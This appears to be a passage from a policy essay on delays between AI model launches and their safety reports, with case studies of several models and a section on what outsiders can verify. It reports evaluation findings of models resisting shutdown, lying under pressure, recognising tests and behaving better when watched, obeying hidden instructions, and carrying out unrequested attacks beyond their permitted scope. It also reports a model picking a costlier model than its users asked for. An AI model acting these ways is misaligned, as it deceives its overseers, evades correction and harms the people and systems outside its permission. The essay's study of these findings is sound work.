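OpenAI provided a more comprehensive set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. If the investigators had stopped after the planned two days, OpenAI could still have said truthfully that independent experts had examined the incident, but their evidence would have been less complete. An auditor's statement at launch should therefore describe what the auditor asked for and didn't receive.

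### What happens when they disagree

Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors and respond to draft findings, and would record its objections where appropriate. An arbitrator would settle remaining disputes, including those over redactions. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR relies on publicity instead. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the hidden information, and it can do so credibly because it has sometimes read the unredacted text. For example, it received redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report and commented on the redactions in its review (METR (2025)). But if METR said that a redaction hid something important and Anthropic disagreed, readers could not tell who was right.

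A disagreement over the release itself would be more serious. The reported terms don't let METR delay a launch, so its main recourse would be to publish its objections, perhaps weeks after people had started using the model. The third position is too weak if it requires only that an outsider has seen the evidence, because a developer could meet that condition even if the outsider thought the model was dangerous. The auditor also needs to be able to state its view on launch day, even if its full reasoning comes later.

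### Whether users can act on a verdict

A verdict such as "the risk is low" is useful when readers couldn't evaluate the details themselves. Most people can't judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and publishing the evidence could be dangerous. An expert who has seen the evidence can inform them better than a heavily redacted report could.

A hospital deciding whether to connect a model to patients' records needs to know how often the model makes mistakes in medical work and how often it follows hostile instructions hidden in documents. An auditor's general verdict doesn't include these figures, and the acceptable failure rate depends on how the hospital will use the model. Since such figures seldom help attackers, there is little reason to show them only to an auditor.

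Financial auditing is a common model for these proposals, but investors in a public company receive the auditor's opinion together with the company's accounts, while the confidential records behind the accounts stay private. The AI equivalent would be a launch report containing the main results and an auditor's opinion on whether they were accurate and complete. This fits the recommendation in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators maximise transparency by default.

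Verdicts also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that a change to a model or its safeguards can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit to state its assumptions and to lapse when an important one no longer holds. Users would need to know those assumptions to judge whether the verdict still applied to the model they were using.

Showing evidence to an auditor first is a good way to handle catastrophic risks and confidential details, but it is a poor reason to delay publishing ordinary safety results.

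### Two questions of fact

The choice between the three positions depends partly on how often the material that developers publish late would have changed a reader's judgement at launch. Early users lose little by waiting if this rarely happens, but if it happens often, a launch summary can mislead them when they are deciding whether to use the model.

The case for showing full results to regulators and auditors first also depends on how much outsiders can check, both at launch and after the full report appears. An auditor's approval is worth less if nobody can tell what the auditor was allowed to see, and publishing the full report promptly helps less if readers still have to take the developer's word for the results.

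## What the later reports added in the cases of 2025 and 2026

The table lists seven releases, with each publication gap counted from the day the public could first use the model.

| Model | First public access | Launch summary | Full report | Publication gap | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | Announcement with a list of limitations | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | None known |
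| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Announcement that never mentioned safety | Six-page card on 16 April 2025; longer report on 28 April | 22 days to the card, 34 to the longer report | The release was "experimental" |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | None | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | None known |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Full system card | 5 February 2026; sabotage report on 10 February | Zero for the card, 5 days for the sabotage report | The card said the second report would follow "shortly after the launch" |
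| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Safety section of the launch post | Between 13 and 19 April 2026; one version has the date 28 April | 5 to 11 days | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Hacking results on 1 September | 3 September 2026 | Zero | No delay |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed to the public when Google announced it on 30 September 2026 | Announcement | Not yet due by this measure | Not measurable at the announcement | Google wanted a gradual release |

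A late document changes a risk judgement if it gives a careful reader of the launch summary a reason to think the model is more or less dangerous, or to use it differently. If it only supplies methods or exact figures for something the developer had already disclosed, it adds detail, which is still useful because it lets outsiders check the original claim.

### Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 through its Meta AI app and website, and opened a private preview for selected developers. The model was the first from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a unit Meta had created the year before, after its Llama 4 models disappointed users. Readers had good reason to want the evidence this time, because Meta had tuned special versions of Llama 4 to do well on benchmarks and then released different ones. *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) recounts that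 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said the results "were fudged a little bit".

Meta said in its launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), that the model fell "within safe margins across all frontier risk categories we measured given its deployment context". It reported strong refusals of requests about biological and chemical weapons. It also said the model lacked the autonomy or hazardous tendencies needed to carry out the hacking and loss-of-control scenarios that worried the company. Meta said it had tested the model before and after adding safeguards, but it didn't say what the earlier tests had found.

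Kahn's launch-day article, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026), also omitted how dangerous Meta judged the model to be without its safeguards. He reported the model's 98% refusal rate for dangerous requests on one bioweapons benchmark and a worrying result from Apollo Research, the external evaluator.

#### When the report came out

In a newsletter published on Monday 20 April, Williams described a 158-page safety report that Meta had released "last week". This is the best evidence for the release date, which would fall between 13 and 19 April, five to eleven days after launch.

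Two other pages are consistent with the report having come out after the model. On 16 April, the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) described how Meta had used PropensityBench, a test of how models behave under simulated pressure. The launch post doesn't mention PropensityBench, although the university's researchers could have learned of its use from Meta directly. PulseAugur's *Meta AI releases Muse Spark safety report* reproduces, without a date, a social media post in which Summer Yue, the contact for the report, announced that it "is out". She would have had less reason to announce it separately if it had come out with the model.

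One version of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* has 28 April on its cover, which would make the gap 20 days. The most likely explanation is that Meta revised the report after first publishing it. The contents page of the 28 April version lists no change log, so readers can't tell what Meta changed. The figures below come from that version, and some could differ from those published in mid-April.

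The launch post's wording on 8 April is harder to establish. A copy stored on 29 May says that full results "are available" in the safety report, but by then the report had been public for more than a month. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a companion post also dated 8 April, presents the report as part of what Meta was detailing "today", but a few paragraphs later says that such reports "will detail" the company's results. Kahn's article mentions no separate report.

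If the newsletter's date is right, Meta either directed readers to a report they couldn't yet get or changed the post later without adding a note. Copies stored in May can't show which. The difference matters when judging Meta's conduct, because telling readers that evidence is coming is more honest than telling them it is available when it isn't.

#### Dangerous without its safeguards

The most important addition concerned chemical and biological weapons. Meta wrote in the abstract of its report that Muse Spark without safeguards "likely" reached the "high risk" level in its safety framework, and elsewhere that it couldn't rule this out. Under that framework, Meta can release such a model only if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Meta said it had built and tested safeguards that did so.

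The launch claim was therefore defensible. The phrase "given its deployment context" can cover the safeguards, which the post mentioned. But "safe margins" across every category wrongly suggests that the categories were alike. In hacking, Meta was confident mainly because the model wasn't skilled enough to be very dangerous. In chemistry and biology, the model might well have been skilled enough, and the public's safety depended on its refusals.

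If a model is able to help with a weapon, its safety depends on its guardrails, which isn't true of a model that lacks that ability. A government adviser or biosecurity researcher who learned this in mid-April would have had reason to ask Meta different questions from those the launch post prompted, though someone using the app to plan meals would have had no reason to change anything.

Meta also published evidence that made the finding less alarming. It tested several models on what it called high-risk bottlenecks, obstacles to using such weapons in practice. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, against 53.3 for the best of three unnamed open models. On biological threats it scored 50.0, below the best open model's 56.3. If an attacker can already download a model that does about as well, Muse Spark adds less danger than it would if no such model were available.

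The safeguards also did well against direct requests. Meta's deployed system refused 98.0% of the dangerous biology requests in the BioTIER set, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

#### Weaknesses under persistent attack

A model that refuses a direct request may still give in to repeated attempts. Meta tested for this with its own version of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, using another AI model as an attacker that could adjust its approach over several turns of conversation.

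| Test (lower is better) | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn jailbreaks that succeeded | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Harmful agent tasks carried out (AgentHarm) | 26.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| Hidden instructions obeyed (AgentDojo) | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Cyber-misuse attacks that succeeded | 9.0% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
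| Harmless cyber requests refused | 11.0% | 4.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |

The 44.6% comes from a test that covers everything Meta's content policy forbids, so it is not the chance that an attacker will obtain weapons instructions. The test also measures the model without the Meta AI app's additional guardrails. External human testers found a handful of jailbreaks too, and Meta fixed most of them in the app before launch.

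Still, the result bears directly on the launch claim, because Meta's argument about chemical and biological weapons relied on safeguards, and the result was evidence that a patient attacker could get past the model's general defences nearly half the time. Meta claimed "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured" in its companion post of 8 April, but acknowledged "robustness gaps" against adaptive jailbreaks, hidden instructions and the misuse of agents in the full report. Someone who read only the posts would have formed too favourable an impression.

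AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks that take several steps, and Muse Spark did the worst of the four models. Meta described its agent tests as "a forward-looking baseline, not an assessment of today's system". Most of these tests assume that an attacker can exploit outside tools that users have connected to the model. The current product did not allow such connections, which is a fair reason not to apply the 26.0% to the app. Muse Spark also refused only 6.8% of the harmless tasks in the benchmark, compared with 16.5% for GPT-5.4 and 20.9% for Opus 4.6, so some of its compliance may reflect a general readiness to help.

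The figures were more relevant to partners in the private preview, who might connect the model to their own software, and they soon became relevant to many more developers. Weiss (2026) reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that Meta released an update, Muse Spark 1.1, on 9 July. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes how the update opened the model to outside developers and let it call their tools, a setting that Meta had treated as a future possibility in April.

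The full report also qualified the claim about hazardous tendencies. In artificial scenarios, Muse Spark showed some signs of self-preservation and resistance to shutdown. It scored 47.7 on Meta's test of agentic misalignment, compared with zero for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 and 51.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta considered this acceptable because the model lacked the skills to turn such tendencies into a serious threat. For example, it struggled to pursue a hidden goal without visibly doing worse at its main task. That is a reasonable argument about catastrophic risk, but the launch post had not mentioned these tendencies.

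#### What favoured Meta

Some of the later results were better than the launch post suggested. Attackers seeking help with hacking succeeded against Muse Spark in only 9.0% of attempts, by far the lowest rate of the four models, and the app's guardrails reduced this to 8.2%. This low rate came with a high rate of refusals for harmless requests about security. Muse Spark also scored well below Anthropic's published results for Opus 4.6 on two hacking benchmarks, with 65.4% against 93.0% on one and 43.5% against 66.6% on the other. These results support what Meta said about hacking at launch.

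Meta had also disclosed its most awkward outside finding on the first day, in the launch post. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. The model often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Such a model may behave better in tests than in use, which weakens every reassuring test result about its behaviour. The post also included Meta's own preliminary evidence that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in a "small subset" of alignment tests.

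The full report added details useful to specialists, but the worrying part had been public from the start. The "small subset" was three of 20 evaluations, and none of the three concerned dangerous abilities or the decision to release. Meta said they were mainly external tests whose materials were publicly available, so the model may have seen them in training. It also reported that during the evaluations of dangerous abilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested. Meta acknowledged that tests of behaviour alone could not rule out a model clever enough to make its results look credible.

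#### Later versions

At launch, Meta advertised a "Contemplating" mode, in which several copies of the model work on a problem in parallel. It reported that the mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general benchmark, and said the mode would reach users gradually. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* is dated 3 June, 56 days after that announcement. The publication gap may be shorter, since it depends on when the mode first reached users.

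Meta reran only the tests most likely to change with extra reasoning, and again placed the remaining risk in the "moderate or lower" category.

The report for Muse Spark 1.1 is dated 9 July, the day the model was released. Meta said in it that it could no longer rule out a "high risk" level, before safeguards, in hacking as well as in chemistry and biology. This showed that the company could publish unwelcome findings on launch day, which makes the April delay harder to attribute to the difficulty of writing a report.

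### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a six-page card 22 days later. The card added basic information about the model's training, intended uses, benchmark scores and known limitations. It outlined Google's approach to safety testing but left out the results for dangerous abilities, so Bankston's complaint that nobody could tell whether Google had finished its tests was still valid.

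The longer documents that Google published from 28 April onwards supplied the missing results. Google found that the model had not reached any of the company's "critical capability levels", the points at which its safety framework calls for stronger protection. But the model had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, which Google sets below the critical level as an early warning. Google thought a revised version might reach the critical level within months, and had sped up its work on safeguards.

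Critics had worried in March that the model might help with biological weapons, and the later results were reassuring on that point. The early warning on hacking was new and less welcome, since people had already been using the model for weeks. Google arguably harmed itself by waiting, because publishing its results sooner could have eased suspicions about biological weapons.

Google called the charge that it had broken its promises "inaccurate", and the wording of the commitments made that position defensible. Google thought a card wasn't due because it had labeled the model "experimental", but the label doesn't help the people who used the model without a card.

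### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card or any other safety report. Researchers at rival companies objected publicly. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". OpenAI had itself released its deep research tool without a card five months earlier, so he wasn't simply promoting his own company's record.

The closest thing to a launch summary was a social media post by Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, who said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. In terms of Dye's model of disclosure, he told the audience that the evidence existed, which made the continued silence look worse.

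The model card followed on 20 August, 42 days after the launch, and included two results that a cautious reader would have wanted in July. Grok 4 scored about 61% on a test of practical virology problems, while expert virologists average about 22%. xAI said it had added filters to block requests about biological and chemical weapons. Grok 4 also lied in 43% of cases on a test that puts models under pressure to lie, which passed under the 50% limit in the safety framework xAI published the same day.

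Because xAI published its limit and the score together, outsiders couldn't know whether it had chosen the limit before seeing the result. If xAI had published the framework's limit before the launch, the 43% score would be a more meaningful pass.

There was no launch claim for this card to contradict. But a business choosing a model for work that depends on honest answers would have had good reason to hesitate over the second result, and six weeks is a long time to wait for it. The card also left a lot out. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an outside panel of seven experts gave xAI a D- and Meta a D+ for risk assessment, on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The index describes xAI's evaluations as having "gaping holes", including a lack of data on automated AI research. The grades cover more of each company's testing than the Grok 4 card or the Muse Spark report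 alone, but they suggest that a late report can still be a poor one.

### OpenAI's deep research

Deep research is an OpenAI tool that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI released it on 2 February 2025 to customers paying $200 a month, which counts as public access because anyone willing to pay could subscribe. In the announcement, OpenAI warned that the tool could invent facts and had trouble telling authoritative sources from rumours.

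The system card appeared 23 days later, on 25 February, as OpenAI extended the tool to its cheaper subscriptions. It contained a much more serious warning that several of OpenAI's biology tests suggested its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. OpenAI also rated the tool "Medium" for hacking, up from "Low" for o3-mini, a model released two days before deep research.

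This is the clearest case of late material changing a risk judgement. The warning was about where the whole field was heading as well as this tool, and officials and biosecurity researchers could have used it at the start of the month. OpenAI said it had completed its safety tests before giving subscribers access, so it already had the results behind the warning.

The timing was partly defensible. Few subscribers could use the tool in the first three weeks compared with those who got it on 25 February, and the new users had a card from their first day. OpenAI had also judged the tool to be below its "High" threshold, so no finding should have stopped the release. But the price was no safeguard against dangerous users, and OpenAI could easily have included a short statement of the biology result in the announcement.

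### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic published a full system card for Claude Opus 4.6 with the model on 5 February 2026, and a report on the model's sabotage risk five days later. The sabotage report gave the complete argument that the model was unlikely to undermine its users or developers on its own initiative. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

Of the delayed documents in the table, the sabotage report did the least harm by being late. Readers already knew from the card that the decision about automated AI research had been close and that Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff. They also knew the report was coming, so they could treat the company's conclusion as provisional until then. The report gave them the reasoning in a form they could criticise, but it didn't reverse anything in the card.

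However, if the sabotage report had reached a worse conclusion, publishing the card on time would have done little to help customers who had already given the model access to their code for five days.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reversed the usual order with GPT-6 Astra by publishing the most alarming findings before the release. In a post on 1 September 2026, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework, and gave the results of several tests. The full system card followed on 3 September, when OpenAI began giving customers access. OpenAI revised the card on 22 September to cover two more models.

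Customers therefore had the full card from the first day, and had known the main reason for caution two days earlier. The revision of 22 September added information about other models but didn't change the case for Astra. OpenAI published on time even though its model had found previously unknown flaws in other people's software, which is good evidence that a developer with hazardous findings can do so.

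Later outside evidence complicated one of the reassuring claims. OpenAI had announced on 1 September that the older GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to attack the security systems around its tests, while Astra never did. A reader could conclude that Astra was better at staying within its limits.

UK AISI published its own results on 28 September. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) against targets outside its permitted scope, although nobody had asked it to carry out such an attack. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

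The two sets of results point in opposite directions, but they don't measure the same thing:

- OpenAI counted attempts to attack the security systems around a test, and AISI counted completed attacks on other targets.
- A more skilled model will complete more of the attacks it starts, so AISI's figure combines a model's willingness to attack with its ability to succeed.
- AISI switched off filters that protect the public product, so 29.2% isn't the rate that an ordinary customer would encounter.

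Both results can be correct, because Astra may have learned to leave its test environment alone while still exceeding its instructions elsewhere. AISI's result gave anyone who had relied only on OpenAI's comparison a reason to supervise Astra more closely and limit which systems it could reach. OpenAI had published its own card on time, but AISI's result appeared 25 days after the release.

### Gemini 4 Argon

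Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but planned to open it to the public only after a limited trial. The publication gap is measured from the start of public access, so it didn't begin with the announcement.

The limited trial is a stronger reason for waiting than Google had in 2025, when anyone could use the "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Google publishes a full report when it opens the model to everyone, there will be no gap between release and report. If the number of testers grows into the thousands before then, Google will again be relying on a label to justify the delay. The announcement alone is not evidence of whether late material changes the assessment of a model.

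### Why these cases cannot give a rate

The late documents changed a risk judgement for deep research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Muse Spark, and gave the first official evidence on Grok 4. The sabotage report on Opus 4.6, the September revision of the Astra card and the Muse Spark figures on evaluation awareness mainly added detail. Late reports therefore mattered in about half of these cases, but that share is not a reliable estimate for all cases because of how these ones came to attention.

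Journalists and critics are more likely to write about a late report if it contains something surprising. Suppose developers publish 100 reports late and 10 of them change a risk judgement. If the press notices eight of those 10 and nine of the other 90, someone who collects the known cases will find 17, of which eight (47%) changed a judgement, although the true rate is 10%. In this invented example, the press is eight times as likely to notice a report that changed a judgement as one that didn't. If it were only twice as likely, the apparent rate would still be about 18%.

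Selection can also make the problem look smaller than it is. A developer with very bad results may never publish them, so the release can't appear in a list of late reports. This could have happened with some of the many Chinese releases for which SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure.

What counts as a change is also a matter of judgement, especially for someone who already knows the outcome. A biosecurity specialist would see the "high risk" finding on Muse Spark as a major omission, while someone who trusts Meta's safeguards would see it as a technicality.

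A fair estimate would have to start from a complete list of releases and define in advance what counts as a changed judgement. Researchers could give readers only the launch summary, ask them to rate the model's risks and say how they would use the model, then show them the full report and ask again. The 22 Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis found had received safety results only after launch would be a reasonable starting point, because they came from a systematic count rather than from news coverage.

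## What outsiders can verify before and after the full report

A full report gives outsiders more to read, but some kinds of claims are easier to check than others. Anyone can confirm the date on a document, and a researcher with an account and some money can repeat a public benchmark. Hardly anyone outside the company can find out whether the report omits a test that went badly.

| Claim | What outsiders can do with only a launch summary | What a full report adds | What a complete check still requires |
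|---|---|---|---|
| Publication dates and wording | Save a copy and compare it with later versions | A stated date and sometimes a change log | Nothing, if someone saved a copy in time; otherwise the developer's records |
| Scores on public benchmarks | Run the benchmark on the released model | Settings, tools and number of attempts | The developer's own testing software, if it used any |
| Refusal and jailbreak rates | Try their own prompts | How the developer chose its prompts and graded the answers | The private prompts and the transcripts |
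| Capability without safeguards | Very little, unless the weights are open | Scores, and how hard the testers tried | A version without refusals or filters |
| Identity of the tested model | Read the product's name | The exact version or training snapshot | Records linking that version to the one customers use |
| Use inside the company | Nothing | A description of internal use, monitoring and incidents | Internal logs and interviews with staff |
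| Tests run but not reported | Nothing | A list of tests, if the developer provides one | Test records, or employees who know about the tests |

Readers can easily overlook which version of a model was tested. One product name can cover several versions over a few months, and developers often test snapshots from different points in training. Customers can't inspect a closed model's weights to confirm that they match the version in the report.

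Some developers now describe internal use in their system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol has a section on it; Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Readers cannot verify such a section themselves, because only people with inside access, such as the METR staff working at Anthropic, can compare this kind of account with the company's records.

Developers will also deliberately leave some details out of a good full report. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information about biological safety tests into three tiers. Developers would publish benchmark results and the main findings, share in-depth methods with trusted networks, and keep a model's specific vulnerabilities private. Outsiders often need the in-depth methods to repeat a test, so under this scheme most could not fully check a claim about biological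 risk.

### Scores on public benchmarks

A small change in a test's format can hide a real difference between models, so benchmark scores are harder to check than they look. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures, both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress.

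OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran o3 and o1 on a harder format that required them to identify every correct answer. There, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling that kept a better model from scoring higher. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so this wasn't concealment. But someone who read only the report would have underestimated the improvement from o1 to o3.

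Outsiders can sometimes add missing context without special access. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test, but it gives a much better idea of the model's ability than comparing it with earlier Gemini models.

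### An accidental test of GPT-5.2 Pro

In early 2026, two researchers were evaluating the safety of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. They meant to run LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking. Claude Opus 4.6, which was running the test for them, chose the much more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro instead, a mistake that cost about $6,000.

Pro did considerably better than the researchers had expected. On FigQA, the part of LAB-Bench that tests whether a model can interpret scientific figures, Pro without tools scored around 78%, about the same as Opus 4.6 with tools. The researchers looked for an official score to compare with theirs but couldn't find one. OpenAI had published its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* for the GPT-5.2 family on 11 December 2025, the day it released Pro, but the researchers said that Pro itself had no system card.

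They thought Opus 4.6, released 56 days after Pro, was the first model that seemed to outclass it. So their best guess was that the strongest system available for some biology work had been on sale for about two months without any public safety results.

The accident is good evidence that outsiders can discover something a developer hasn't published. It is weak evidence of danger because it involved only one benchmark, and interpreting figures is an ordinary research skill that biologists need far more often than terrorists do.

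#### The inference about GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, again without its own system card. The researchers compared the scores OpenAI had announced for it with those of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro led in areas such as expert-level questions and web browsing, so they predicted that it would also be the best model on the Virology Capabilities Test and on a benchmark of biology tasks for AI agents.

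They inferred this from general ability rather than from test results. They considered it highly unlikely that the model posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters still applied to it. They also said they would bet significant money that OpenAI hadn't tested Pro internally as thoroughly as Thinking, but nobody outside the company could verify this.

#### The shared-weights reply

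Readers replied that the Thinking card already covered Pro because the two share weights. The researchers accepted that they should have looked into this, corrected their post and acknowledged that others had raised the problem as far back as o3-pro. They kept their recommendations, because someone who misuses Pro benefits from the whole system. OpenAI tested the later GPT-5.5 Pro separately only where it thought the difference mattered, though Mowshowitz thought this was fine in most cases.

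One reader suggested that outsiders could test the shared-weights argument by asking the Thinking model the same question many times, having a model choose the best answer, and comparing the results with Pro's. If the chosen answers were about as good as Pro's, the Thinking card would be a reasonable guide to Pro. If they were much worse, the card would probably understate what Pro can do. The comparison would be rough because OpenAI doesn't show customers the model's full reasoning.

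The researchers wanted an existing organisation to assign one to three people to test new systems soon after release. They saw cost as the main obstacle. A single benchmark costs $6,000, so a full set of tests would be too expensive for most volunteers, though cheap for a developer.

### When an outsider gets a different number

Refusal rates are harder to replicate because developers have good reasons to keep their most harmful prompts private. Suppose a developer reports that its model complies with 2% of harmful requests. An outsider tries 200 harmful prompts and the model complies with 12, or 6%. The 95% confidence interval for that result is about 3.5% to 10.2%, which excludes 2%.

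Chance alone is unlikely to explain this result. If the true compliance rate for the outsider's prompts were 2%, the model would comply with about four of the 200 on average, and the probability of 12 or more would be less than one in a thousand.

The developer's figure also has a margin of error, which depends on the number of prompts. If the 2% came from one failure in 50 prompts, the interval would run from about 0.4% to 10.5%, and the two results would be compatible. If it came from 40 failures in 2,000, the interval would be about 1.5% to 2.7%, and the difference would need another explanation. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the launch summary gives only the percentage.

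#### Different prompts

Suppose the developer did use 2,000 prompts. The two sides could be testing the same model honestly with a different mix of prompts:

| Tester | Direct requests | Jailbreaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 18 of 1,800 (1%) | 22 of 200 (11%) | 40 of 2,000 (2%) |
| Outsider | 1 of 100 (1%) | 11 of 100 (11%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |

The model behaves identically in both tests. The outsider's total is three times as high only because half the outsider's prompts were jailbreaks, compared with a tenth of the developer's. The grading could also differ, for example if the developer counted only complete answers as harmful and the outsider also counted partial ones.

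#### A changed model

The developer may have updated the model after testing it, or tested it inside an app with extra filters while the outsider used the version sold to programmers. In either case, the 2% figure could be correct for the system the developer tested but misleading about the one the outsider used.

#### A false claim

The developer may have dropped prompts that the model handled badly, graded its answers too generously, or tested a more cautious version than the one it released. The outsider's result is consistent with all of these explanations but doesn't prove any of them.

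#### Which details would decide

The full report could resolve much of the disagreement if it gave the exact model version, the active safeguards, the mix of prompts, the grading rule and some sample prompts. The outsider could then compare results for direct requests and jailbreaks separately. In the example above, both pairs of figures would match.

If the figures still differed, the outsider would need access to the original version and either the developer's prompts or help from someone allowed to see them. A rate near 2% on those prompts would support the developer's claim, while a rate near 6%, with the same version, settings and grading, would suggest that it was false. If the developer had withdrawn the original version, outsiders might never learn whether the claim was true.

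Without those details, a developer could answer almost any outside result by saying the outsider had tested something else, so a bare figure of 2% is very hard to disprove.

### What external evaluators add

External evaluators can test things that customers can't. UK AISI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. Evaluators can also choose their own tests, so a developer has less chance to report only the tests that suit it.

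However, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that internal teams and external evaluators often work under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely. A short test is much better at finding a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. One success shows that the model has the ability, but an evaluator who fails for three days might have succeeded on the fourth with a better prompt.

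METR's account of its Hugging Face investigation discloses these limits well. METR and Redwood stated how much time they had and what OpenAI restricted, including the range of dates they could examine. Readers can therefore trust the findings about those dates more than any suggestion that nothing similar happened at other times.

Permission to publish matters as much as access. SecureBio follows a common standard from the AI Evaluator Forum and its own rules, and has tested several models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It published its own report on GPT-5.5 independently of OpenAI, and plans to publish more where this helps transparency. But it needed Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's August Risk Report. Readers therefore can't tell from an evaluator's general policy alone whether it was free to publish in a particular case.

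### What reviews of documentation have found

Several groups have studied what developers publish, without testing the models themselves. Their results give some idea of how much a full report usually adds.

#### The AI Transparency Atlas

Mamirov and colleagues built software to score the public documentation of 50 models. The score has eight weighted sections, including safety evaluation (25%), critical risks such as weapons and hacking (20%), and training data (15%). For each item, the software searches the web, and three language models judge by majority vote whether the information is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The whole exercise cost less than $3.

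The best companies, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80%, while most scored below 60%. The largest losses were on deception (148 points, or 74% of those available), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these items is worth four points per model, or 200 across the 50 models.

The Atlas is useful for finding missing topics, but a high score doesn't mean that a developer tested its model well or told the truth. For example, xAI was among the top scorers, but the expert panel behind the *AI Safety Index* later gave it a D- for risk assessment. Mamirov and colleagues don't report checking the software's judgements against those of human readers. A score taken months after a launch also doesn't show whether the report was published on launch day or six weeks later.

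#### Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's card with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or large computing budgets and others on settings that customers couldn't use. It found similar practices at the other companies, but credited Anthropic with disclosing more than they did about competitors' results and about test questions leaking into training data.

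Simula was more critical of how Anthropic presented bad news. UK AISI had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Protection against hidden instructions and the handling of self-harm had also worsened. Anthropic reported all this in the card, but Simula said it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. A launch summary written from such headlines would be more misleading than the card, because readers would not have the detailed results to check. Readers also need the rates behind the seven-fold increase, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would be less worrying than one from 10% to 70%.

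When Simula published its article, Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with an American export-control order, so nobody outside the company could have rerun even the simple tests. Once a model is shut down, outsiders can still read its report but can check it only for consistency.

#### Results across many models

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and scoring method, and found that 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. The missing detail was usually the limit on answer length or the setting that controls how random the model's answers are.

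For 180 pairs of models and benchmarks that both developers and independent testers had reported, developers supplied none of the basic details and independent testers supplied 16.6%. The true figures could be higher, because some of the missing details may be in documents that the collection didn't capture.

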